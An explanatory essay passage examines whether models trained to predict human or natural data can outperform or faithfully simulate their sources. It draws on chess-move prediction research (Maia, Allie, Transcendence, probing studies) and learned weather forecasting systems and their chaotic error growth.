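Suppose the password is 20 random letters (94 bits) and the hash is 256 bits long. If the page printed the password first, a model that could compute the hash would lose 94 bits on the password and nothing on the hash. If the hash comes first, a model that cannot reverse it loses 256 bits on the hash, which looks random, and another 94 on the password. A predictor with unlimited computation would lose 94 bits in either order. A page generated by the model that cannot reverse the hash would show a plausible hash followed by a password that doesn't match it, an error the person who made the original page could hardly make.

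Finzi and colleagues prove that the order matters in this way for any one-way permutation, a scrambling of the possible inputs that is easy to compute and hard to undo. They also trained networks on rows of cells that are each on or off, where a simple rule repeatedly updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A network reached the lowest possible loss when it had to predict the final row from the starting row, but not when it had to work backwards. In another experiment, they hid some of the starting cells and had the network predict the row four steps later. A tiny program can generate this data, but the computation needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every way of filling them in.

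Ordinary writing has the same asymmetry in a milder form. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the point in a murder mystery where the murderer's name appears. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards, but a model has to infer the name from the clues.

Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes. People make errors without trying, but an observer has to know someone well to predict *which* errors they will make, as with the student who had his own way of adding fractions. When a predictor cannot infer the hidden cause, it can at best spread its probabilities over the possibilities, as weather forecasters do when small measurement errors have grown too large.

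In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky concludes that the task developers train language models on "is harder than being an actual human". Some reviewers on LessWrong, an online forum, accepted his examples but not this comparison. One replied that the task of being a human also rewards more than human ability, since a cleverer human would do better at it. A defender took the sentence to mean only that human-level ability is not enough to do the training task perfectly, and added that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. It means that training to predict human text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. It doesn't establish how far a particular model gets, which depends on the model's size, design and data.

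### Outplaying the training examples

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only to predict weak chess players can play better than the best of them. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to continue the written records of games from the chess site Lichess, without showing them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, and others on games with limits of 1300 and 1500. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its lower levels.

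The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature. Before drawing a move, the program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at a temperature near 0 the program almost always picks the most probable move.

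This helps, for example, in a position where 40% of weak players find the good move and the rest split evenly among six different blunders, 10% each. An accurate predictor gives the good move a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1, it blunders as often as the players do. At 0.5, the chance of the good move rises to 73%, and near 0 it is almost 100%. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote in which the players' separate errors cancel out.

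Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting the low temperature is necessary. If every player is equally likely to have supplied the move, a perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. Moves drawn at a temperature of 1 therefore score the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from about 23% to 30%. Much of the benefit came from large improvements in relatively few positions, where a blunder might have decided the game.

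The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with slips. In support, they found that the stronger group's moves varied less, at least in positions common enough to compare. A majority vote cannot remove an error that most of the voters share. Zhang and colleagues also caution that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human expert.

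Lowering the temperature made the networks better at the task without changing what they had learned, but it also made them less accurate at predicting the people in the data. In the example above, a forecast of 100% for the good move would have an infinite log loss as soon as someone blundered. A model sampled at a low temperature no longer simulates a typical weak player, even if it learned only from weak players.

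In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues looked for other ways a model could surpass its sources. They trained language models on text from simulated experts about a world of invented people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, as in the chess experiment.

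Voting fails when experts share the same misconceptions, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer writes only about law, a cryptographer writes only about codes, and each is right about their subject. An accurate predictor will be right about both subjects, even at temperature 1. With enough such specialists, Abreu and colleagues' models became almost perfect, although each expert knew at most 10% of the facts.

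Combining knowledge proved much harder. Some questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as who employs a certain person and where that employer is based. A billion-parameter model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When the model was allowed to write out the intermediate fact, it got over 60% right. Preliminary tests suggested that larger models would gain little without that step, so the models' ability to combine facts seems to have limited them more than the knowledge in their training data did.

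### Forecasting a stronger player

A predictor can know something about an agent whose behaviour it could not reproduce. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. If asked to guess the next move, he would choose the best one he could find, whichever man was playing, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

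A forecaster can predict the result of a chess game from past results, without predicting the moves. On the usual chess rating scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and a forecaster can use that figure without knowing the rules. The higher rating is evidence that the player finds good moves, and many different sequences of good moves lead to a win. The forecaster can give that whole group of sequences a high probability while having little idea which of them will occur.

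In a later discussion of the essay, one reader objected that coin flips have the same property. Nobody can predict each toss, but anyone can predict that a long series will contain about 50% heads, and a coin has no intelligence. The reader is right that predictable results from unpredictable steps are not a sign of skill. Another commenter contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine. Once we know the probability of every bounce, we can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom. But the commenter argued that knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict who wins, because we also need to know that he is trying to win.

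This is true of an amateur's probabilities but not of perfect ones. Someone who knew the exact chance of every move by both players in every position could calculate the chance of a Kasparov win, just as they could for the pinball machine. An amateur's forecasts for Kasparov mix good moves with moves that only look good to an amateur. Playing out a game by sampling from these forecasts would produce an amateur's game, which Kasparov's side might well lose. The amateur's direct forecast of the result would be much better than the one implied by the move forecasts, so the two would contradict each other. Some such inconsistency may be unavoidable. Finzi and colleagues show that a predictor with limited computation that correctly models a one-way function in the easy direction cannot also obey Bayes' rule.

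A chess teacher asked to write out a likely game between Kasparov and a beginner could write convincing moves for the beginner. But she could give Kasparov only the best moves she could find herself, so the Kasparov in her game would play no better than she does.

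## Can one model predict both weak and strong chess players?

Researchers can check forecasts of weak and strong chess players one move at a time, because the website Lichess publishes its users' games along with both players' ratings. A predictor can take a position and a rating and forecast the move, and anyone can compare that forecast with the move the player made. The best chess programs have been stronger than every human since about 2005, so they at least have the skill to cover the whole human range.

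### Ratings, grades and matched moves

The Elo system measures a player's skill by results. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and the change is larger when the result was a surprise. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points therefore means about 76%. Lichess uses a descendant of the system, on which the average rating was 1525 in 2020, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that some players on the site are 2,600 points apart, or thirteen such steps. A rating only has meaning relative to the other people in the same pool, so 1500 on one site may not equal 1500 on another.

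Chess programs, known as engines, can grade each move by scoring positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that we can treat these scores as the truth when the engine searches extensively. A formula then converts the score into a chance of winning. Lichess's formula gives a player who is a pawn ahead about a 59% chance, and giving away a knight in a level position lowers a player's chance from 50% to about 25%. Most of the studies below call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more.

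Researchers usually measure prediction by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. They normally leave out the first few moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

Even a perfect predictor would score far below 100%, since the same player may choose differently in the same position. In the earlier example, where 40% of weak players find the good move, the best possible guess is right only 40% of the time. The measure also ignores the probabilities a model gives to the other moves. A model can therefore score fairly well by guessing sensible moves, even if it predicts mistakes poorly. Results on blunders, and on log loss where researchers report it, are a better test of the claim about weak agents.

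### Strong engines that predict people poorly

Chess sites have long offered engines as opponents, weakened usually by limiting how far ahead they can search. Players complained that these opponents, though easier to beat, did not feel human. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether weakening an engine makes it a better predictor of weak players. They built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for every 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and ran 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading engine, with search depths from 1 to 15.

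Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth and the players' rating. Every version did best on the strongest players. If weakening the engine had made it play like a weak human, the shallow versions should have done best on the weakest players. Even for 1100-rated players, the best predictor was about the strongest version of Stockfish available, although it played far better than they did.

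The paper then tested Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Stopping its training early gives a series of weaker players. The early versions matched about a quarter of human moves and the strongest up to 46%, but no version matched players at one level much better than players at other levels. One intermediate version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept the general design of Leela's network for their own model, Maia, but trained it on human games instead of self-play. They trained nine separate networks, each on 12 million games from one rating band, to predict the move the person made. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength on the same number of self-play games. The five networks with exact published figures correctly predicted 50.8% to 52.9% of moves by the players they predicted best, and each network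 did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. The lowest accuracy for any Maia network across these rating bands was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equals the best result for any engine on any group.

Task skill and predictive accuracy are therefore related but distinct. Leela predicted people better as it grew stronger because people are also trying to win, so a program that finds good moves will often pick the same ones they do. But among the deeper versions of Stockfish, large differences in strength barely affected accuracy. Maia, a far weaker player than either engine at full strength, predicted people better than both because it was trained to do so.

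When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted positions by how bad the human's move was, every model was less accurate on worse moves, but Maia still beat Leela at almost every level of error, including blunders. They also trained a network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and the engine's score for the position.

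### When looking ahead helps

Engines get much of their strength from search, in which they play out possible continuations before choosing a move. Adding even a little search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This seemed to show that analyzing positions more deeply makes a model worse at predicting people.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the damage depends on how freely the search can overrule the human pattern. In their version, a move gets credit for how well it turns out in the search, but the program pays a penalty for moving away from Maia's probabilities. With a heavy penalty the program plays almost exactly like Maia, and with a light one it plays whatever the search prefers. They tried five settings:

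| Players predicted | Maia without search (%) | Best setting (%) | Lightest penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

The right amount of search improved the forecasts at every skill level, but by only 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 for the strongest. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead, so a model that also looks ahead predicts more of their moves. An 1100-rated player plans less, and a search with a light penalty mostly finds good moves that the player would have missed.

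Search matters more when the model plays whole games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a model called Allie that treats a game as a sequence of tokens, with both players' ratings first and then one token per move. They set Allie to imitate someone of its opponent's strength and had several versions of it, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Without search, Allie performed like a 1134-rated player against opponents rated around 1100, but only like a 2136-rated player against opponents rated around 2500. A version that searched more in positions where people usually think longer performed like a 2528-rated player against the stronger group.

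The two versions had almost the same move-matching accuracy, 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it, but their strength against experts differed by nearly 400 points. Most moves in a game are probably easy enough for either version, and a few critical ones decide the result. In *Transcendence*, too, most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Such positions have little effect on an average over all moves, so high accuracy does not guarantee that a model imitates an expert convincingly.

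Greenblatt described this same gap between forecasts and rollouts, but in Allie it appeared with the strongest simulated players. The simulated weak players stayed at their intended level over complete games. One opponent praised Allie for making human mistakes, unlike a weakened Stockfish, whose errors he called absurd. Others complained that Allie blundered too much late in the game. All of them knew they were playing a program, so their impressions are weaker evidence than the game results.

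### One model for every rating

The original Maia used nine networks, one for each skill level, so it showed only that the same design could learn to predict each level separately. The networks' predictions were also inconsistent from one level to the next. For a given position, the 1300 network might predict the right move, the 1400 network a terrible one and the 1500 network the right one again, although real players do not improve like that.

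Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one, Maia-2, which receives the position and the rating bands of both players. On the original test games, averaged over three broad groups of players, it matched 53.3% of the players' moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network, 44.5% for the best version of Leela they tried and 40.4% for the best Stockfish. It had 23 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the nine networks together. Although Maia-2 learned from all levels at once, its predictions still varied with the player's level. In a separate test that changed only the rating of the player to move, the predicted move changed in up to 22% of positions.

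Maia-2 was also more consistent. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its average perplexity was 4.07, against 4.67 for the best Maia network. Perplexity is another way of expressing log loss, and a perplexity of 4 is the same loss as giving four moves equal probability, or 2 bits. Maia-2 therefore improved on the whole set of probabilities as well as on the top guess.

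A network trained only to win can also be adapted to predict human players. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) kept the weights of a trained Leela network unchanged and attached a second network that uses a written prompt to adjust the first one's calculations. The prompt might give a player's rating, the time limit or the opening. At the start of training, the second network had no effect, so the system chose the same moves as Leela's network. After training on human games, the system's predictions shifted smoothly with the rating in the prompt, and its accuracy was competitive with that of models built specifically to predict people. What a network learns about chess by training to win is evidently useful for predicting weak players, once another part of the system has learned how they play.

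### What larger models gain

Maia-3 is the most accurate predictor of human moves in these studies. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it in three sizes in *Chessformer*, a paper named after the model's design. The design is a Transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts how the squares influence one another based on the position. The model represents a player's rating as a blend of two learned vectors, a weak one for a rating of 0 and a strong one for 5000. For a 1000-rated player, the blend is 80% weak and 20% strong.

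Monroe and colleagues compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from games on Lichess:

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1 |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6 |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4 |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9 |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7 |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0 |
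| Maia (nine networks) | 92 million | 51.6 |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI did not design for chess, yet it predicted people's moves better than Maia or Maia-2 did. It had an advantage in this comparison because it saw the whole game so far, while the other two saw only the current position. Later language models can play well. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate the playing strength of GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and of Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 on the Lichess scale. These ratings do not measure how well either model would predict a beginner's moves.

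Maia-3 improved on the earlier models over a wide range of ratings, but its lead grew with the rating. For very strong players, it beat the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points. Increasing its size from 5 to 79 million parameters also helped several times as much with strong play as with weak play. For the weakest players, accuracy levelled off at around 50%.

Monroe and colleagues explain that plateau by separating two sources of error: randomness in the behaviour, which no model can remove, and whatever the model has failed to learn. Weak players are inconsistent, so the first source is large, but their ideas are simple, so even a small network learns most of what there is to learn. Strong players are more consistent and harder to understand, so a larger network has more to gain. On this explanation, the plateau doesn't imply that capable models struggle with weak agents.

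The explanation fits the results, though nobody has measured how random weak players' moves are. How much of their play counts as random also depends on the information the model gets. When Monroe and colleagues gave their small model the seven previous positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, and weak players accounted for most of the gain. Some moves that had looked random were predictable from how the person had been playing. More information about an individual might therefore raise the accuracy plateau even though a larger network would not.

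Extra capacity helped most in predicting the strongest players, where small models fell short, and it did not worsen predictions of the weakest. This is encouraging for the claim that a predictor's capability limits how strong an agent it can predict, but not how weak. However, these networks are tiny by the standards of modern language models. They also all had the players' ratings and roughly equal numbers of games from every level, advantages that a language model lacks when it reads ordinary text.

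Monroe and colleagues also used the Chessformer design to strengthen the chess engine Leela. They trained a network with this design on games Leela had played against itself, put it into the full Leela program, and ran 2,000 games against Leela with an older network of about the same size. At the fastest of three time limits, the new version won 846, lost 223 and drew the rest, a gain of about 112 Elo points. Versions of Leela using the design later won three computer tournaments that included Stockfish. The network that predicts people and the one that strengthens the engine are separate and were trained differently, so no single model does both jobs here. But the results show that a better design can improve both, and that designers do not have to give up strength to predict people well.

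### What happens to the model's knowledge at a low rating?

When Maia-2 predicts that an 1100-rated player will leave a knight undefended, it could reach that prediction in two ways. The low rating might stop the network from detecting that the knight is under attack. Or the network might detect the attack and still give the blunder a high probability, as a chess teacher would. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to distinguish between these possibilities.

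The first step was to collect positions in which the rating setting clearly changes Maia-2's prediction. The model's top move had to be a blunder at the lowest setting, then switch to the best move at some higher setting and stay there at every setting above that. About 1.15 million positions from Lichess games qualified.

Next they defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check exactly from the board. Most concern a single square, such as whether the piece on it has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and danger to the king or queen. For each concept and each of the 11 rating settings, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the concept is present. They used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would have scored 50%.

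The probes were right 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed from the lowest rating to the highest. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Those trained at the highest rating were right about 93% of the time at the lowest, without retraining. The network still represented attacked pieces, forks and pins in nearly the same form when it predicted a blunder.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network could use it to find a better move. To test this, Jiao and colleagues froze all but the network's last layer, which turns internal activity into move probabilities and holds about 8% of the parameters. They retrained that layer to choose the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, and tested it on new positions. With the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from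 14.4% to 82.8%. In the highest band they report, it rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%, so retraining removed most of the difference between the weak and strong settings.

To test whether the new layers had only memorised how to respond to the network's low-rating activity, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activity from the highest rating setting. These layers still found the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200, although they had not been trained on any examples from that range. The last layer can only reweight what reaches it, so the activity reaching it must already have contained most of the information needed to find the better move.

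They also changed the model's predictions without retraining it. They broke the network's activity into thousands of separate features, found those most associated with the relevant concept, and amplified them. This raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%. The probes' accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Making the network's existing information about a threat more influential was enough to correct many of the mistakes it had predicted.

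These results support the idea that a network can predict a blunder the way a teacher would. It can forecast a weak player's mistake while still holding much of the information needed to avoid it, just as a teacher who knows how to add fractions can predict a student's wrong answer.

However, these figures come only from positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating and already finds the best move at its highest. The 14.4% is low because the positions were chosen for those blunders. In positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, the model may not have the knowledge needed to find the best move. Retraining also did not uncover general expert skill, since a layer trained on one concept generally did worse than the original when Jiao and colleagues tested it on positions about other concepts.

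All 172 concepts also describe the board as it stands. None requires planning several moves ahead, which is much of what separates strong players from weak ones. Tang and colleagues got a more mixed result when they examined Maia-2 with similar probes. The probes could read simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, equally well at every rating, but they read Stockfish's overall judgement of the position more easily at high ratings than at low ones. Giving the network a low rating may therefore weaken its assessment of who is winning while leaving the simple facts intact.

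Maia-2's design probably also accounts for some of the stability. The first part of the network processes the board without the ratings, which enter only in the last two blocks. By then the network has already computed a good deal of information about the position, which would be lost only if the later blocks erased it. A language model processes a description of a weak player before or alongside everything else, so it could behave differently. Jiao and colleagues studied one chess model and do not claim that language models work the same way.

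### Inferring a player's strength from the moves

Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie receive the players' ratings as an input, whereas a language model usually has to infer an author's ability from the text. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found that a language model with 50 million parameters learns to infer chess players' skill from their games. He trained it only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written out as text, without giving it the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

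Karvonen then trained a probe to tell from the model's internal activity, between the 25th and 35th turns, whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random weights, so a fair amount of the answer is available from the text without training the network. Training added 21.2 percentage points. The task was also easier because it left out the players in the middle, who made up most of the data.

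The skill estimate affects the moves the model predicts. Karvonen averaged the model's activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages to represent skill. Subtracting this difference during play cut the model's score against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300, from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it raised the score to only 72.3%, so in ordinary games the model already played nearly as well as it could.

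The model played worse than it could after a strange opening. When Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Some of that drop could come from unfamiliar positions, but the probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. This is a reasonable inference for a predictor, because people who open with ten nonsensical moves usually go on playing badly. Adding the skill direction raised the score to 43.2%, so much of the bad play had come from the model's estimate of the players' skill.

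## Does the claim hold for weather and other systems without goals?

The chess players in these studies were trying to win, so a predictor that could find good moves had an advantage. The weather has no goal and no task skill, so we can measure only how accurately a predictor forecasts it.

"Predicting the weather" can mean three tasks. A network trained on atmospheric data forecasts the weather itself. A language model given a column of temperatures has to continue a series of numbers. A language model partway through a news story about a storm has to predict what the journalist chose to report. janus's remark about the weather comes from an essay on language models, but the strongest evidence for it comes from networks that process no text.

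### How a learned model forecasts the weather

Google's WeatherNext 2 (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*) represents the atmosphere as numbers on a grid of about a million points. Each point has six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at each of 13 heights, and six more near the surface, so one state of the atmosphere is a list of about 87 million numbers.

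The network takes the two most recent states, six hours apart, together with 32 random numbers, and calculates a state for six hours later. The program then feeds that state back in as the latest one and draws new random numbers for the next step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. Repeating the process with different random numbers gives a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 16 of 64 forecasts show rain in Oslo on Friday, the chance of rain is 25%.

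This is a rollout like a language model's, except that the weather model uses only the last two states, while a language model can use all the text so far.

Nobody gives the network the equations of air flow. It learns from an archive of past weather, in which meteorologists have combined decades of observations into complete states. During training, the network makes two forecasts of each quantity at each place, and its score is

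average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|,

where x and x′ are the two forecasts, y is what happened, and lower is better. Suppose the wind tomorrow is equally likely to be 0 or 10 metres per second. A network that always forecasts 5 scores 5. A network that forecasts 0 half the time and 10 half the time is also off by 5 on average, but its two forecasts differ by 5 on average, so it scores 2.5. Like log loss, this score is strictly proper, and a network does best by matching the true odds.

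Greenblatt's warning that accurate prediction does not guarantee good rollouts applies here too. In the last stage of training, Alet and colleagues scored the network on rollouts of up to eight steps, which helped but wasn't essential. One of their trained copies still produced forecasts that became unstable as they ran forward. They found this by inspecting its forecasts for a whole year, and trained a replacement.

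### How good are the forecasts?

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now operates a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, IFS. The AIFS version that makes a single forecast began operating on 25 February 2025, and the ensemble version followed on 1 July (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*). Several days ahead, the errors of the learned versions are typically 5–15% smaller than those of their physics-based counterparts. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to make them too weak. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), an AIFS forecast is about as good as an IFS forecast for 12 to 24 hours earlier.

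ECMWF introduced second versions of AIFS on 12 May, when it also upgraded IFS (ECMWF, 2026). The upgrade changed the data from which AIFS starts its forecasts, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some scores fell, most of all in the Arctic. Training on early data from the new system recovered part of the loss. A learned predictor can evidently get worse when the source of its inputs changes slightly, even though the weather behaves as before.

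Google's current weather model, WeatherNext 3, makes a new forecast every hour and supplies Google Search, Maps and the Gemini app, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3* (3 September 2026). *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's errors for conditions above the surface were about 5% smaller than those of WeatherNext 2 over the year 2024, which is equivalent to about six hours of extra warning. Forecasting traditionally gained about a day of warning per decade. In a live test from 1 July to 11 August 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat the second version of the AIFS ensemble by about 10% in the first week of the forecast, though six weeks is a short trial.

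The models have grown as they have improved. GenCast, the predecessor of WeatherNext 2, had about 57 million parameters and, by Google's count, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on over 96% of the measures tested. WeatherNext 2 combines four networks of about 180 million parameters each, and its errors were on average 6.5% smaller than GenCast's. WeatherNext 3 uses larger networks again, but size was not the only change. It was also trained on 20 more years of past weather and receives satellite images. It did worse on the strength and extent of cyclones, about which its ensembles were too confident. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger network overfitted the limited cyclone data.

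These results support the claim that a more capable predictor can be better at predicting a system with no goals. They do not test whether general intelligence makes such predictions worse, because these networks can only forecast the weather.

### Why forecasts run out

Weather forecasts get worse with each day ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A standard toy example takes a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 3.9 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.200, this gives 0.624, then 0.915, then 0.303. Starting from 0.201 gives nearly the same numbers at first, but at the 11th step the first series is at 0.34 and the second is at 0.72.

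The rule fits on one line and involves no chance. Even someone who knows it perfectly can't forecast the 11th number if their measurement of the starting value is off by 0.001. Being cleverer would not help, and a better measurement would help only a little. With an initial error of 0.000001, a thousand times smaller, the forecast is off by a similar amount by about the 25th step, 14 steps later.

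In the toy example, ever better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely. They help less with the atmosphere, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to larger scales. Suppose that errors take 5 days to spread from ordinary weather systems to the whole hemisphere, 2.5 days from clusters of storms to weather systems, 1.25 days from single clouds to clusters, and so on, halving at each smaller scale. The total time is then at most 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days, however small the original error. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue for a limit of this kind, at about two weeks. Meteorologists often use the term "butterfly effect" only for this fixed limit, and not for ordinary chaos.

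Forecasters today are limited mainly by much larger gaps in what they know. Rasp and colleagues measured the effect of one such gap by running WeatherNext 3 in two ways. In one, the network started a new forecast every hour, using the latest satellite images. In the other, the same network started a new forecast only every six hours. The hourly forecasts gave two to three hours of extra warning for rain. Since the network was the same, the whole improvement came from fresher information.

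*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with GraphCast, an older Google weather model. For past dates, researchers adjusted the model's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that followed. From these adjusted states, GraphCast's forecasts stayed skilful for at least 33 days. Forecasters can't use this method for real forecasts because it requires knowing the outcome. The improvement was also smaller when another model started from the same states, so some of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own errors. Still, GraphCast could forecast far better than it normally does when given a better starting state.

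When a good predictor has no useful information about a particular day, it forecasts what is usual for the place and season. A 30% chance of rain may be the best possible forecast for a day two months away, just as 50% is the best forecast for heads on a coin toss.

### Can a good forecaster be a bad simulation?

Researchers can use the butterfly effect to check whether a learned model behaves like the atmosphere or only forecasts it well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran this check on Pangu-Weather, a learned model that had slightly outperformed the leading physics-based system on standard measures. They started it from several slightly different states and tracked how far apart the forecasts' winds drifted, then did the same with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of air flow.

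When the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in real measurements, the two models broadly agreed, though after three days the variance among Pangu's forecasts was about half that among ICON's. Selz and Craig then made the initial differences 1,000 times smaller. ICON's forecasts diverged within hours, as expected from theory. Pangu's diverged at nearly the same slow rate as before, and after three days their variance was too small by a factor of about 100,000. If Pangu's behaviour were realistic, accurate enough measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

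The problem persists in newer models. In a follow-up with six learned models, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig found that some showed no fast early growth of small forecast differences. In others, the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it depended on the type of processor that ran the model. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models built to produce ensembles, including AIFS. Differences among their forecasts spread to larger scales and grew realistically there. But the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly, and the three without built-in physics did not move energy from small scales to large ones as the atmosphere does. All three studies started their forecasts from the same day, 26 June 2021, which had strong storms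 over North America, so their results are not fully independent.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data. The archive records the atmosphere on a coarse grid at intervals of hours, so it leaves out the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest. A network can learn how those motions affect large weather patterns on average without learning how they magnify errors. On this account, the same data explains both the accurate forecasts and the missing butterfly effect.

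They tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training networks of the same design on records that varied in completeness. The networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. The networks trained on all the variables, sampled at the shortest interval, showed something like a butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

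Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It has separate networks for different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network came much closer to the rapid error growth seen in ICON, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. One could reconstruct large-scale patterns up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward-running counterpart could predict them up to 9.1 days ahead. Conventional equations fail almost immediately when run in reverse because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing those processes magnifies every small error. The learned version of the atmosphere is smoother than the real one, which makes it easier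 to run in reverse.

None of this makes the forecasts less accurate. The archive contains no pairs of days that differ by only a butterfly's wingbeat, so a network's behaviour on such pairs had no effect on its training loss. But that behaviour does weaken janus's comparison between a trained model and the laws of physics. The laws would give the right answer from any starting state, including ones nobody has recorded, while these networks are reliable only for states like those they were trained on.

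### Language models and series of numbers

A language model is a more direct test of janus's remark, because it learned mostly from human writing. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), researchers gave language models series of numbers generated by known rules and had them continue each series without extra training. Some series were chaotic, including ones from the rule 3.9 × x × (1 − x), and some had random noise added. Because the researchers knew each rule, they could compare the models' probabilities for the next number with the correct ones.

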